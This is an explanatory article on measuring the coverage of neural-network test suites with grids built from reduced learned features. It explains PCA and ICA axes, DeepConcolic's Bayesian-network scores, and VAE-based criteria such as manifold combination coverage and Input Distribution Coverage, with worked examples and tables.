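# Coverage grids built from reduced neural-network features, and what the projection hides

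## What is a coverage grid built from learned features?

A coverage grid measures how varied a set of tests for a neural network is. It divides the possible inputs into a finite number of cells, and testers count how many cells their tests reach. The divisions follow features that a network has learned from data, not rules written by a person. If a feature is easy to interpret, it might be the thickness of the pen stroke in an image of a handwritten digit. Since a network may represent one input with hundreds or thousands of features, testers first compress them to a few numbers and build the grid on those.

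The idea comes from software engineering. A test suite is the collection of inputs on which testers run a program, usually with the correct output for each. Testers can't try every input, so they want a sample that exposes many different problems within a limited budget. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish failures from faults, both of which are commonly called bugs. A failure is an input on which the model's output is wrong. A fault is the underlying cause that a group of failures shares, and it can be in the training data, the model's definition or the training software. If a digit classifier's training data contained almost no sevens with a crossbar, that one fault could cause hundreds of failures on crossed sevens.

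This makes the number of failures a poor measure of a test suite. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) observe in *DeepXplore* that, for image models, anyone can produce many failures with the same root cause by making tiny changes to one failing image. Testers therefore also want a measure of spread, which is what a coverage criterion is meant to supply. The criterion is a rule that lists targets and defines what a test must do to reach one. The coverage score is the share of the targets that a suite reaches.

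### From lines of code to neurons

For ordinary programs, the targets are pieces of code. Statement coverage counts the instructions that ran at least once, and branch coverage counts how many outcomes of each "if" occurred. Both are used because a test cannot expose a faulty line that it never executes. Some industries make the score a condition of release. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) cites a European space-software standard that requires 100% statement coverage at two levels of criticality.

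None of this applies to a neural network. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023) explain in *Input Distribution Coverage* that conditions in an ordinary program decide which statements run, whereas in a network every neuron computes for every input. The code runs much the same series of multiplications and additions each time. The answer depends on the weights, the millions of numbers set by training, which a line count doesn't measure. Pei and colleagues tested fifteen networks and found that ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to run 100% of the Python code in every one. For most of the networks, a single input was enough.

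Most experiments in this field use one or more of three image collections. MNIST consists of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 colour training images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cats and trucks. The Udacity driving images come from a self-driving-car challenge that the online school Udacity ran. They are frames from a camera behind a car's windscreen, each paired with the human driver's steering angle at that moment.

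Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead of lines of code. A neuron is a small computing unit that combines numbers from the previous layer and outputs one number, its activation. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one input in the test suite. With activations rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and a threshold of 0.75, the ten inputs that had run all of the code activated at most 33.1% of the neurons in any network, and only 0.3% in one large photograph classifier. Even the full MNIST test set activated just 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three digit classifiers, so the score could still distinguish a less thorough suite from a more thorough one.

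A year later, Ma and colleagues refined this coarse on/off count with k-multisection neuron coverage. It records the lowest and highest activation of each neuron over the training data, divides that range into k equal sections, and counts the sections that a test suite reaches. A network with n neurons then has k × n sections to cover. These sections resemble the bins of a coverage grid, but the criterion scores each neuron separately, so a suite can reach every section of two neurons without containing an input on which both are high.

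The deeper problem is using the neuron as the unit of coverage. Pei and colleagues conceded that one cannot always match a neuron to a particular property of the input, and Byun and colleagues ask what it means for a neuron to go uncovered and what a tester should do about it. The score also changes for irrelevant reasons. Byun and colleagues compare two equally good networks, one built mostly on the sigmoid function, whose output is always above 0, and one on the tanh function, whose output runs from −1 to 1. With a threshold of 0, a single input gives the first network nearly full neuron coverage, while the second scores far lower on the same tests. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) report in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a survey of 89 papers, that by 2021 doubts about the reliability of such criteria had grown enough to slow the field for a time.

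### The four steps

Coverage criteria built on learned features still rely on counting, but they count something different. The procedure has four steps, which are easy to follow using handwritten digits as an example.

Building a coverage grid starts with choosing how to represent the input. An MNIST image arrives as 784 brightness values, one per pixel. These values work poorly for a grid because moving a digit one column to the left changes dozens of them without changing anything a reader would care about. A neural network turns the image into a different list of numbers at each layer. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and later ones to larger parts of the object. The list at a given layer is the input's feature vector, also called an embedding or an activation vector.

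The next step is the projection, a function that maps the feature vector, or in some methods the image itself, to a few numbers. The two usual tools are principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and the autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. Each of these numbers is one axis of the grid. Suppose there are two, and they happen to measure the thickness of the pen stroke and the slant of the digit.

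The third step divides each axis into intervals, called bins. Thickness might be divided into thin, medium and thick, and slant into left, upright and right. Testers set the boundaries from the training data, for example by making all bins equally wide or by giving each bin an equal share of the training inputs. A cell is a combination of one bin from each axis, such as "thick and left-leaning", so this grid has nine cells.

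Last, the tester runs every test input through the same projection and binning and marks the cell it lands in. The coverage score is the fraction of the grid's cells that are marked. If a suite of 500 digits fills only the four cells that combine thin or medium strokes with an upright or right-leaning posture, it scores 4/9, or 44%. Adding another 500 digits of the same kinds doesn't change the score, but adding one thick, left-leaning digit raises it to 56%.

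Byun and colleagues applied the procedure to MNIST digits, using two axes of ten bins each. Forty-five test images covered 34 of the 100 cells, with similar images sharing cells. The researchers had deliberately left out every 2 and 6, and some of the empty cells were where those digits belong. It would have been much harder to work out which tests to add from a list of uncovered neurons.

Thickness and slant are simplified examples, however, because learned axes come without labels. An axis may blend thickness with slant, or track some regularity that has no name. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (Byun and Rayadurgam, 2020) also uses thickness to introduce its method, but states that nobody controls which human-understandable feature, if any, an axis encodes. The tester gets only "bin 3 on axis 1, bin 7 on axis 2", and has to look at images that fall there to find out what that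 means. Dola and colleagues accept this in exchange for not needing the human expertise that tools with hand-designed axes require.

The procedure also assigns a cell to any input of the right shape and size. A photograph of a shoe, shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels, gets two numbers from the projection and a cell from the binning, as if it were a digit of some thickness and slant. The photograph is an out-of-distribution input, meaning that it is unlike the inputs the training data represent. Dola and colleagues define such inputs as those with a very low density of training data around them. If the tester counts them, meaningless inputs can raise the coverage score. Their method filters inputs before they reach the grid and records coverage only for those that pass.

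### Why the grid needs so few axes

A grid with k bins on each of d axes has kᵈ cells, whereas scoring d neurons separately with k bins each gives kd targets. Because the grid has a cell for every combination of bins, it can register combinations, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of axes. *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation* (Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues, 2021) includes among its examples a small MNIST classifier with a layer of 42 neurons. With two bins per neuron, that layer has 84 targets if the tester scores each neuron alone, and about 4.4 trillion cells if the neurons serve as the axes of a grid.

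Each test lands in exactly one cell, so a suite of 10,000 tests can cover at most 10,000 cells. On a grid of trillions, any suite that could be assembled would score practically zero. A worse problem is that when cells vastly outnumber tests, the score does little more than count the tests, because even near-duplicates often land in different cells and almost any new image adds coverage. The score can distinguish variety from repetition only if similar tests have a fair chance of landing in the same cell, which requires few axes, coarse bins or both.

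A usable grid therefore requires projection. But projection discards most of the feature vector, so two inputs that differ only in the discarded part become indistinguishable.

### Whose features supply the axes

At the end of the 2010s, testers began to reduce learned features before counting coverage. Guo and colleagues describe DeepStellar, a 2019 method that compressed the internal state of a recurrent network (one that reads a sequence one step at a time) and counted the compressed states that tests visited. In 2020 Byun and Rayadurgam defined coverage on the variables of a variational autoencoder (VAE), an autoencoder whose compressed variables follow a roughly Gaussian distribution. Dola and colleagues credit them with being the first to compute coverage this way. In 2021 Berthier and colleagues used PCA and a related technique to extract features for coverage from the layers of the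 tested network. Later methods include Input Distribution Coverage in 2023 and CIT4DNN in 2024, which generates new tests from combinations of a generative model's compressed variables.

These methods divide over where the feature vector comes from. Berthier and colleagues take it from the network under test. They record the values of a layer's neurons over the training data, reduce them to a few features and cut each feature into intervals; the simplest of their scores counts intervals one feature at a time, and another takes in combinations across neighbouring layers. Their case for doing so is that the neuron is only the smallest unit of a network's syntax, and that meaning resides in the features that groups of neurons encode. A criterion that looks inside the tested model in this way is white-box. Byun and Rayadurgam, by contrast, train a separate model on the same kind of images and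 never open the one under test, which makes their criterion black-box. (Guo and colleagues use a finer scheme, in which reading activations without weights or gradients is "gray-box". For grids the two-way split does the job, because what matters is whose representation supplies the axes.)

Developers may retrain a network hundreds of times, and each round makes a white-box score out of date because the activations change, and the bins with them. A black-box grid stays the same, and one grid can serve several competing models, but its axes describe the images rather than the task. Dola and colleagues give the example of footage from a forward-facing car camera, which might be used to train one network to predict collisions, another to keep the car in its lane and a third to detect pedestrians. The three networks would learn different features from the same frames because each task depends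 on different things in them. A white-box grid is built from these task-specific features. An autoencoder has no access to the task and tends to represent whatever helps to rebuild the picture, including the colour of the sky.

### When two inputs share a cell

Every coverage criterion relies on an assumption about the inputs it does not distinguish. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), who built the tool DeepTest to apply neuron coverage to Udacity driving models, explicitly assume that the network behaves similarly on inputs with similar neuron coverage. They treat such inputs as one equivalence class, so a single sample from each class is enough. In a coverage grid, each cell serves as an equivalence class. A second test in the same cell does not raise the score, and Byun and colleagues consider this an advantage because it stops duplicates from inflating coverage.

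It is a merit only if the model treats the inputs in a cell alike, and nothing in the four steps guarantees that. Two 4s can match in thickness and slant while one has a nearly closed top that leads the classifier to label it a 9. Even a smaller difference can change the output. Pei and colleagues show a pair of road images that are identical except that one is slightly darker. The driving network correctly steers left for the lighter image but steers right, into the guardrail, for the darker one. A grid with no axis for brightness, or with bins too wide to separate the two images, would count them as one test.

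The loss affects which failures testers find when they use the grid to choose tests, as they often do when running or labelling every available image would cost too much. In experiments by Byun and colleagues, a program goes through a large pool of images in random order and keeps only those that reach a new target. Suppose that a cell contains a hundred images from the pool and that the model fails on five of them. The program keeps the first one it reaches. There is a 95% chance that the model handles that image correctly, in which case the program discards all five failures and still marks the cell as covered.

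## How does PCA turn a network's activations into coverage axes?

The projection's axes determine which inputs share a cell, and PCA is the simplest way to choose those axes. *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) describes PCA as non-parametric, meaning it has no settings to tune. The tester decides only how many axes to keep.

To find axes for one layer of a network, a tester first runs the training inputs through the network and records the layer's neuron values for each input. The tester then centres the values by subtracting each neuron's average, and computes the covariance matrix, a square table with one row and one column per neuron. Its diagonal holds each neuron's variance. Every other entry holds the covariance of two neurons, which is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. To calculate a covariance, the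 tester multiplies the two neurons' centred values for each input, adds up the products and divides by the number of inputs minus one.

The axes are eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. For a covariance matrix, the eigenvalue equals the variance of the data along that direction. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the direction in which the inputs' activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to those before it. The tester keeps the few with the largest eigenvalues. An input's score on a kept axis is the sum of its centred neuron values, each multiplied by the eigenvector's weight for that neuron.

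Here is a made-up layer with just two neurons, A and B, and five training inputs. Both neurons average 10.

| Input | Neuron A | Neuron B | Score on axis 1 | Score on axis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 16 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | −10 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 14 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 13 | 6 | 0 | −5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron A has a variance of 36.5, neuron B has a variance of 26, and their covariance is 18. The leading eigenvector, which becomes axis 1, has weights of 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, and its eigenvalue is 50. The second eigenvector has weights of −0.6 for A and 0.8 for B, and its eigenvalue is 12.5. Input 1 is 8 above average on A and 6 above average on B, so its score on axis 1 is 0.8 × 8 + 0.6 × 6 = 10.

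Explained variance is the share of the total variance that the kept axes retain. For a layer of n neurons and a grid of d axes, it is

explained variance = (sum of the d largest eigenvalues) / (sum of all n eigenvalues)

If the tester keeps only axis 1, the explained variance is 50 / 62.5, or 80%. The other 20% includes every difference between inputs 3, 4 and 5. All three score 0 on axis 1, although neuron B ranges from 6 to 14 across them, so a grid with only that axis would put them in one cell however finely the tester divided it. PCA preserves variance, which may not be the right thing to preserve, as a later section discusses.

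### Rescaling, rotation and ICA

PCA depends on the scale of each neuron's values. If neuron B's values were ten times as large, axis 1 would lie almost entirely along B, with weights of 0.07 for A and 0.998 for B, and it would explain 99% of the variance instead of 80%. Neuron A would then have almost no influence on the grid, even though the inputs were the same.

Testers can prevent this by standardising first, dividing each neuron's centred values by their standard deviation so that every neuron has a variance of 1. In the example, A and B then get equal weights and the explained variance is 79%, whether or not B's values were multiplied by ten. But a neuron that hardly varies then counts as much as one that varies a lot, even if its small fluctuations are noise. *A Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks Using Bayesian Network Abstraction* (Alshareef, 2023) standardises a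 digit classifier's activations before applying PCA, while Berthier and colleagues implemented PCA both with and without this step. An explained variance means little unless the tester also reports whether they standardised the activations.

*Seven confluence principles*, a statistical study of atomic charges, explains that if two eigenvalues are equal, any rotation of their eigenvectors gives an equally good pair. This is harmless for compressing data, since the rotated pair retains the same variance. But the bins of a coverage grid run along the axes, so rotating them can change which inputs share a cell. Exact ties are rare in real data, but near-ties are more common, and with them a slightly different sample of training inputs can be enough to rotate the axes by a large angle.

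Independent component analysis (ICA) is the other linear method that Berthier and colleagues use. PCA produces axes whose scores are uncorrelated, but uncorrelated scores can still depend on each other. In the table above, the correlation between the two axes is zero, yet any input that scores 10 on axis 1 scores 0 on axis 2. The four corner cells of a three-by-three grid on those axes would be empty.

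ICA looks for directions whose scores carry as little information about one another as possible. In Alshareef's description, the procedure first centres and rescales the data so that the variance is 1 in every direction, then searches for the directions in which the scores look least like a bell curve. It does this because a mixture of several independent quantities usually looks more like a bell curve than any one of them does. Unlike PCA's axes, ICA's directions need not be at right angles in the original space. ICA also finds them all together, not one by one in order of variance, so a tester has no built-in ranking for deciding which to keep. The choice between PCA and ICA may matter little in practice, since Berthier and colleagues saw no effect on the coverage that their test generator reached.

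### Cutting each axis into intervals

Berthier and colleagues apply PCA or ICA separately to each layer they want to cover, using each neuron's value before its activation function (a final step such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero). They call each axis they keep a hidden feature of that layer, and they offer three ways to divide it into intervals, which form the bins of the grid.

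Two of these methods, the equal widths and equal counts already described, can give very different intervals. For example, if the training scores are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 12, using three equal widths puts six scores in the lowest interval, one in the middle and two in the highest. Using equal counts puts three in each, with boundaries at about 1.5 and 3.5, so 4 and 12 share an interval and 1 and 2 are separated. Equal widths give rare values their own intervals, while equal counts make finer distinctions among common values.

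The remaining option uses kernel density estimation to set the interval boundaries. The method places a small bell curve on every training score and adds the curves together, giving a smooth line that is high where scores are crowded and low where they are sparse. The researchers put a boundary wherever this line crosses a chosen minimum density, and at any prominent dip that stays above the minimum. Clusters of similar scores then tend to stay together, and stretches with few or no training inputs become separate intervals.

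None of these methods uses the correct labels, so an interval can mix inputs of different classes. Berthier and colleagues expect the best choice to depend on a layer's function and depth, but they leave this as a hypothesis.

They add two open-ended intervals to the equal-width and equal-count ones. The new intervals cover everything below the lowest training score and everything above the highest, and values there are assumed to correspond to corner cases for the network. No training input used to build the grid falls in either interval, so a suite can earn a full score only by including inputs more extreme than any in training. Dola and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach and exclude out-of-distribution inputs before counting. An extreme score on one axis doesn't prove that an input is meaningless, but a tester who aims for 100% on such a grid needs some other check that the unusual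 inputs it requires are realistic.

### The Bayesian network and its two scores

A full grid over every feature of every layer would have far too many cells, so Berthier and colleagues organise the features into a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of random variables in which arrows show direct dependencies and each variable has a table of probabilities. Each feature is a node, and its intervals are the values the node can take. Arrows run from every feature of one chosen layer to every feature of the next.

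A feature in the first of these layers has a table with one probability per interval, for example 0.7 for scores below 2 and 0.3 for scores of 2 or more. A feature in a later layer has a conditional table with one row for each cell of the preceding layer's grid, where a cell is one combination of that layer's intervals. Each row gives the probability of each of the feature's intervals when the input falls in that cell.

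The training data fix the axes, the boundaries and the arrows. To score a test suite, the tester recalculates the probability tables by counting the suite's inputs. In Alshareef's formulas, the probability of an interval is the share of inputs that land in it. A conditional probability is that share among only the inputs that land in the given cell of the preceding layer.

The basic measure is feature coverage. Let V be the set of all features, mᵥ the number of intervals of feature v, and rᵥ the number of those intervals whose probability under the test suite is at least ε, a small threshold. Then

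feature coverage = (1/|V|) × Σᵥ (rᵥ / mᵥ)

Coverage is the share of intervals reached on each feature, averaged over the features with equal weight. *Weight-based Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks*, by Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues, later weighted the features by importance instead.

Because rᵥ depends on a probability, not a count, feature coverage can fall when a tester adds tests. Suppose ε is 0.01 and one test in a suite of 50 lands in a rare interval. The interval's probability is 0.02, so it is covered. If the tester adds 150 tests that land elsewhere, the probability drops to 0.005 and the interval is no longer covered. Setting ε below one divided by the number of tests prevents this drop in coverage. Coverage can't fall in the previous section's simple grid, because a marked cell stays marked.

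Feature coverage scores intervals one at a time, so it cannot register a missing combination. That is the purpose of feature-dependence coverage. Let V⁺ be the features in every layer except the first, and cᵥ the number of cells in the layer before v. The conditional table of v then has mᵥ × cᵥ entries. Let sᵥ be the number of entries that satisfy at least one of two conditions: the conditional probability is at least ε, or the interval's overall probability is below ε. Then

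feature-dependence coverage = (1/|V⁺|) × Σᵥ (sᵥ / (mᵥ × cᵥ))

The condition about overall probability exempts intervals that the suite never reaches. Feature coverage already counts these gaps, so the dependence score does not penalise them again. A suite can therefore score 100% on dependence while missing some intervals, as Berthier and colleagues saw in their experiments. For this reason, they also define a combined score, the product of feature coverage and the dependence score.

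Their worked example has three layers, with two features per layer and two intervals per feature. They calculate from the last layer's tables that one feature's intervals have probabilities of about 0.725 and 0.275, and the other's about 0.4 and 0.6. The test suite reaches all four of these intervals, and they assume that it also reaches every interval in the other layers, so feature coverage is 1.

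The dependence score is lower. Four features lie beyond the first layer. Each has two intervals, and the layer before it has 2 × 2 = 4 cells, so each conditional table has 8 entries. The two features in the middle layer have all 8 covered. In the last layer, each feature has one entry with a probability of zero, which leaves 7 of 8. The score is therefore

1/4 × (2 × 8/8 + 2 × 7/8) = 15/16 ≈ 94%

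Each zero means that some of the suite's inputs fall in a particular cell of the middle layer, but none of those inputs falls in a particular interval of the last layer. A tester could try to create an input that does both, though such an input may not exist.

### Why the tables grow so fast

The dependence score takes more computation than feature coverage because its conditional tables grow quickly with the number of features. If every feature has m intervals and the preceding layer has p features, each table has m × mᵖ entries. An example by Alshareef and colleagues, with three intervals and two features per layer, has 27 entries per table. With five intervals, a table has 625 entries for three features and nearly 49 million for ten.

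Berthier and colleagues acknowledge this exponential growth and respond by using few features and intervals. Their method avoids a single grid over the whole network, but each row of a conditional table is still a cell of a full grid over one layer.

### What a user sets in DeepConcolic

The method is part of DeepConcolic, a free testing tool from the University of Liverpool. The user names the layers to cover and chooses how to extract features. PCA is the default, and the alternatives are ICA and a memory-saving version of PCA. The user also sets the number of training inputs to use, the number of features to extract per layer (2 by default) and the number of intervals to cut each feature into (also 2 by default). A separate option adds the open-ended intervals.

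In *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks*, Berthier, Sun and colleagues (2021) demonstrate the tool on a classifier for Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images in the same format as MNIST. They cover three layers, this time using ReLU outputs, and fit PCA on 10,000 training images. They ask for three features per layer and three intervals per feature, and two open-ended intervals bring the total to five per feature. The resulting Bayesian network has 9 nodes, 18 arrows and 45 intervals.

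When the user chooses PCA, the tool also prints the explained variance of each layer:

| Layer | Values per image | Axes kept | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ReLU layer | 21,632 | 3 | 16.6% |
| Second ReLU layer | 5,184 | 3 | 18.6% |
| Third ReLU layer | 100 | 3 | 46.7% |

In the two larger layers, more than 80% of the variance lies outside the axes. The researchers acknowledge that many changes in the neurons' values will therefore barely register on any axis. They suggest that further tuning could help the axes capture more of the variance, and argue that even a small share is enough for generating new tests. This is reasonable, because a generator only needs some direction in which to push an image. But the axes are less useful for measuring how varied a test suite is, because images that differ only outside them count as the same.

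The tutorial's other example is a network that recognises activities such as walking and sitting from 561 measurements by a phone's motion sensors. Three axes explain between 61% and 76% of the variance in each of its five layers. The same options produce only three intervals per feature instead of five. The middle one spans the entire range of the training data, and the other two are open-ended. One input within the training range on every feature scores 33.3% on this grid, and adding more such inputs doesn't raise the score. A random sample of 100 correctly classified test inputs reached 40%. Because the grid makes no distinctions within the training range, that low score doesn't indicate a narrow sample.

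The dependence scores that the tool prints should also be read with caution. On Fashion-MNIST, 100 test images scored 81.4%. Each conditional table in that network has 625 entries, and an image can reach only one entry per table, so 100 images can reach at most 16% of each table's entries. The exemption for unreached intervals is unlikely to explain the difference, because when Berthier and colleagues measured feature coverage with 100 images, the images reached 39 of the 45 intervals, and the six they missed were all in the first layer, which has no conditional tables.

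The tool therefore seems to count many entries that no image reached as covered. This is probably because the counting formula divides zero by zero whenever no test lands in a cell of the preceding layer, so the software has to fill that row with a default. If the default gives every interval an equal probability, the whole row passes the threshold. Whatever the cause, 81.4% cannot be the share of combinations that the 100 images reached.

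### Why the projections are linear

PCA and ICA are both linear: a score is a weighted sum of neuron values plus a constant. Berthier and colleagues restricted their study to such projections for a practical reason. The requirement that an input should land in a given interval then becomes a pair of linear inequalities,

lower boundary ≤ w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b < upper boundary

where the a's are the neuron values, the w's their weights on the axis and b the constant. Linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best solution under linear constraints, can handle these directly, and this is how their tool searches for new tests that reach an empty interval. A non-linear projection such as t-SNE, which people often use to draw high-dimensional data in two dimensions, offers no such inequalities.

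The restriction applies to generating tests, not to measuring coverage. Both scores are defined for any projection that assigns a number to each input, and Alshareef lists a non-linear version of PCA among the extraction methods the group implemented.

Linear axes have a clear weakness when used only for measurement. Suppose a layer's values trace out a ring as an object in an image turns through a full circle. The angle alone identifies every position on the ring, but PCA needs two axes to do so, each explaining half of the variance. If the tester keeps only one axis, almost every position has the same score as another on the other side of the ring, and the grid puts both in the same cell.

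## How does an autoencoder supply the axes instead?

An autoencoder's axes can curve to follow the data. It has two networks: an encoder, which turns an input into a few numbers called latent variables, and a decoder, which turns those numbers back into an input. Training needs no labels. It adjusts both networks to make the decoder's output match the original input, often by minimising the squared difference between the two, summed over all pixels.

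PCA needed two axes to describe the ring of turning objects, but an autoencoder could record the angle in one latent variable. Because a ring has no ends, the encoder has to cut it somewhere to fit it onto a single axis. Objects turned by 1° and 359° look almost the same, but if the cut falls between them, they land at opposite ends of the axis.

### The manifold hypothesis

A few latent variables can describe an image only if images vary in few ways. The manifold hypothesis is that real-world data, such as images, lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Such a surface is called a manifold, meaning that any small patch of it is nearly flat. The Earth's surface is a manifold in three-dimensional space, and two coordinates are enough to locate any point on it.

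The hypothesis is true by construction for dSprites, a set of artificial images that researchers use to study autoencoders. Each image has 64 × 64 = 4,096 pixels and shows one white shape on a black background. Five features determine every pixel: shape (square, ellipse or heart), size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. Nobody knows how many features determine the pixels of a photograph.

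*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* (Dola, 2023) illustrates the idea with a "Swiss roll", a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions. Once the sheet is unrolled, two coordinates describe every point on it. Points in the gaps between layers also have three-dimensional coordinates but aren't on the sheet, and Dola compares them to invalid test inputs. A linear projection can only flatten the roll, which may press different layers together.

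### What the divergence term adds

A plain autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct its inputs, so its latent variables may range from −3 to 900, form scattered clumps, or place unrelated images side by side. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder, which constrains these variables.

For each latent variable j, the encoder of a VAE outputs a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ. These define a bell curve of plausible values for that input. During training the decoder receives a random draw from the curve,

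zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼεⱼ

where εⱼ is noise from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The loss for an input x is

loss = −E[log p(x | z)] + Σⱼ ½(μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ²)

The first term is the reconstruction term, where p(x | z) is the probability the decoder assigns to the original input x given the draw z, and E is the average over draws. If the decoder models pixel noise as Gaussian with fixed variance, this term amounts to the squared error, apart from constants.

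The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, here the input's bell curve from the standard Gaussian. It is zero only when the bell curve has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A latent variable with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 3.8 to the loss, and one with a mean of 20 and the same standard deviation adds 202.

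Training needs both terms. If the divergence were zero for every input, all inputs would have the same code and the decoder could produce only an average image. If training minimised reconstruction error alone, the encoder could shrink the noise and spread the codes without limit. With both terms, the codes of the whole training set roughly follow a standard Gaussian, and the curves of different inputs overlap.

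The overlap also puts similar images near each other, as Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) explain in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*. When two inputs have overlapping curves, some draws could have come from either, and the decoder may reconstruct the wrong one. That error adds little to the loss if the two images look alike, so the loss is lower when similar images are neighbours.

Dola and colleagues argue that this structure makes binning possible. The Gaussian gives every axis the same known range, so one set of boundaries works for all of them. Nearby codes decode to similar images, so images in the same bin should resemble each other. The Gaussian also indicates which cells valid inputs could plausibly reach. In their view, a tester can't meaningfully partition a plain autoencoder's latent space or work out how much of it is reachable. That is slightly too strong, because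 a tester could still take boundaries from the training data, as Berthier and colleagues do with PCA scores. But images in the same bin might then not resemble each other.

### Manifold combination coverage

Byun and Rayadurgam call their VAE-based criterion manifold combination coverage (MCC), and first defined it as a condition that a suite either meets or fails. They divide each latent variable into k sections of equal probability mass, and the suite must contain at least one input for every combination of sections. Byun and colleagues later wrote the measure as a score. For a test suite A and a VAE with d latent variables,

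MCC(A) = |{ρ(q(x)) : x ∈ A}| / kᵈ

The function q encodes an input as d numbers, and ρ replaces each number with the index of its bin, from 0 to k − 1. The curly brackets denote a set, so a cell counts once no matter how many inputs land in it. In the earlier example, 45 digits covered 34 cells of a grid with d = 2 and k = 10, so the score is 34/10², or 34%.

In their first experiment, Byun and Rayadurgam use the encoder's means as q and discard the standard deviations. If they sampled q from the means and standard deviations, the same image could land in a different cell each time.

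Byun and colleagues set the bin boundaries from the training data, giving each bin on an axis an equal share of the training inputs. They do this because a trained VAE never matches the Gaussian exactly and its latent variables stay somewhat correlated. Equal shares correct for a non-Gaussian distribution along one axis, but not for correlation between axes. If the values on two axes rise and fall together, the cells that combine a high bin on one with a low bin on the other may stay empty even though every bin on each axis contains inputs.

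Byun and Rayadurgam tested MCC on EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters in the same format as MNIST, with 28,000 images of each digit. They trained a VAE with eight latent variables on MNIST and cut each variable into three bins, giving 3⁸ = 6,561 cells. They compared MCC with neuron coverage and with neuron boundary coverage, which counts how many neurons a suite pushes above or below the range seen in training.

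| Test suite | MCC | Neuron coverage | Neuron boundary coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One digit at a time | 14.1–29.9% | 73.3–73.4% | 0.5–6.7% |
| All EMNIST digits | 83.6% | 73.5% | 14.6% |
| MNIST training images | 88.8% | 73.5% | 0.0% |

Neuron coverage could not distinguish 28,000 images of the digit 1 from 280,000 images of all ten digits. MCC gave the 1s 14.1% and the full set 83.6%. (The zero for boundary coverage is automatic, since training images cannot leave the training range.)

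The researchers also used Cramér's V to measure the association between the digit an image shows and the targets it reaches. The scale runs from 0 for no association to 1 for complete association. MCC scored 0.83, neuron boundary coverage 0.42 and neuron coverage 0.13. The VAE never received the digit labels, so its cells captured much of the difference between digits from the images alone.

However, the cells don't separate the digits cleanly. The ten single-digit scores add up to 214.6%, while the digits together cover 83.6% of the grid, so each covered cell is shared by about 2.6 different digits on average.

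The training images also left about 735 cells empty. If the eight axes were independent and their bins equally full, 60,000 images would put about nine in each cell, and probably no more than one cell would be empty. Either the axes depended on one another or the bins fitted them badly. In both cases, there may be cells that no real digit can reach, which would make a score of 100% impossible.

### Input Distribution Coverage

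Dola and colleagues designed Input Distribution Coverage (IDC) with such impossible cells in mind. They also criticize MCC for counting out-of-distribution inputs, keeping latent variables that carry no information, and requiring every combination of values across all axes. They illustrate IDC with four dSprites test images and a VAE with ten latent variables.

IDC starts by filtering out-of-distribution inputs. Its main detector calculates a "likelihood regret". It measures the probability a trained VAE assigns to the image, trains the encoder a little further on that one image, and measures again. The probability rises a lot for an unfamiliar image but barely for a familiar one, so IDC discards the image if the increase exceeds a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold for dSprites using digits, clothing, random noise and blank images as examples of what to reject. In the example,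 the filter removes one of the four tests, an entirely black image.

This is the slowest step because it involves retraining for every test. It took 8,216 seconds for 10,000 MNIST images, more than 99% of the total running time. The ODIN detector was about 13 times faster per image on CIFAR-10 tests, though the researchers note that likelihood regret is generally more accurate.

IDC then encodes each remaining image, again using only the means, and drops the noise dimensions. A noise dimension is a latent variable that the VAE doesn't use. For every input its mean stays near 0 and its standard deviation near 1, so its divergence is close to zero and it gives the decoder no information about the input. In a separate dSprites VAE with six latent variables, Dola and colleagues varied one variable at a time and looked at the decoded images. Five variables changed the horizontal position, vertical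 position, size, rotation and shape. The sixth changed nothing, and its average divergence was 0.0014, about a thousandth of the others'.

Keeping unused variables makes it impossible to cover a grid fully. In one VAE for Fashion-MNIST, the test images reached only the middle two of the 20 bins on such an axis, leaving 18 that no image could fill. IDC drops any variable whose average divergence is below 0.01, a threshold the researchers chose by inspecting their own VAEs. Another variable in the same VAE was just above the threshold, so IDC keeps it, although the images never reach nine of its 20 bins and full coverage is impossible there too.

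The number of axes left depends heavily on the type of VAE. Dola and colleagues tried three types. The β-TCVAE and FactorVAE encourage the latent variables to be independent, while the Two-Stage VAE trains a second VAE on the first one's codes to bring them closer to a Gaussian. The table shows how many latent variables remain after IDC drops the noise dimensions. It uses the larger β-TCVAE for each collection.

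| Images | β-TCVAE | FactorVAE | Two-Stage VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 9 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 of 16 | 8 of 8 | 15 of 16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11 of 64 | 25 of 32 | 63 of 64 |

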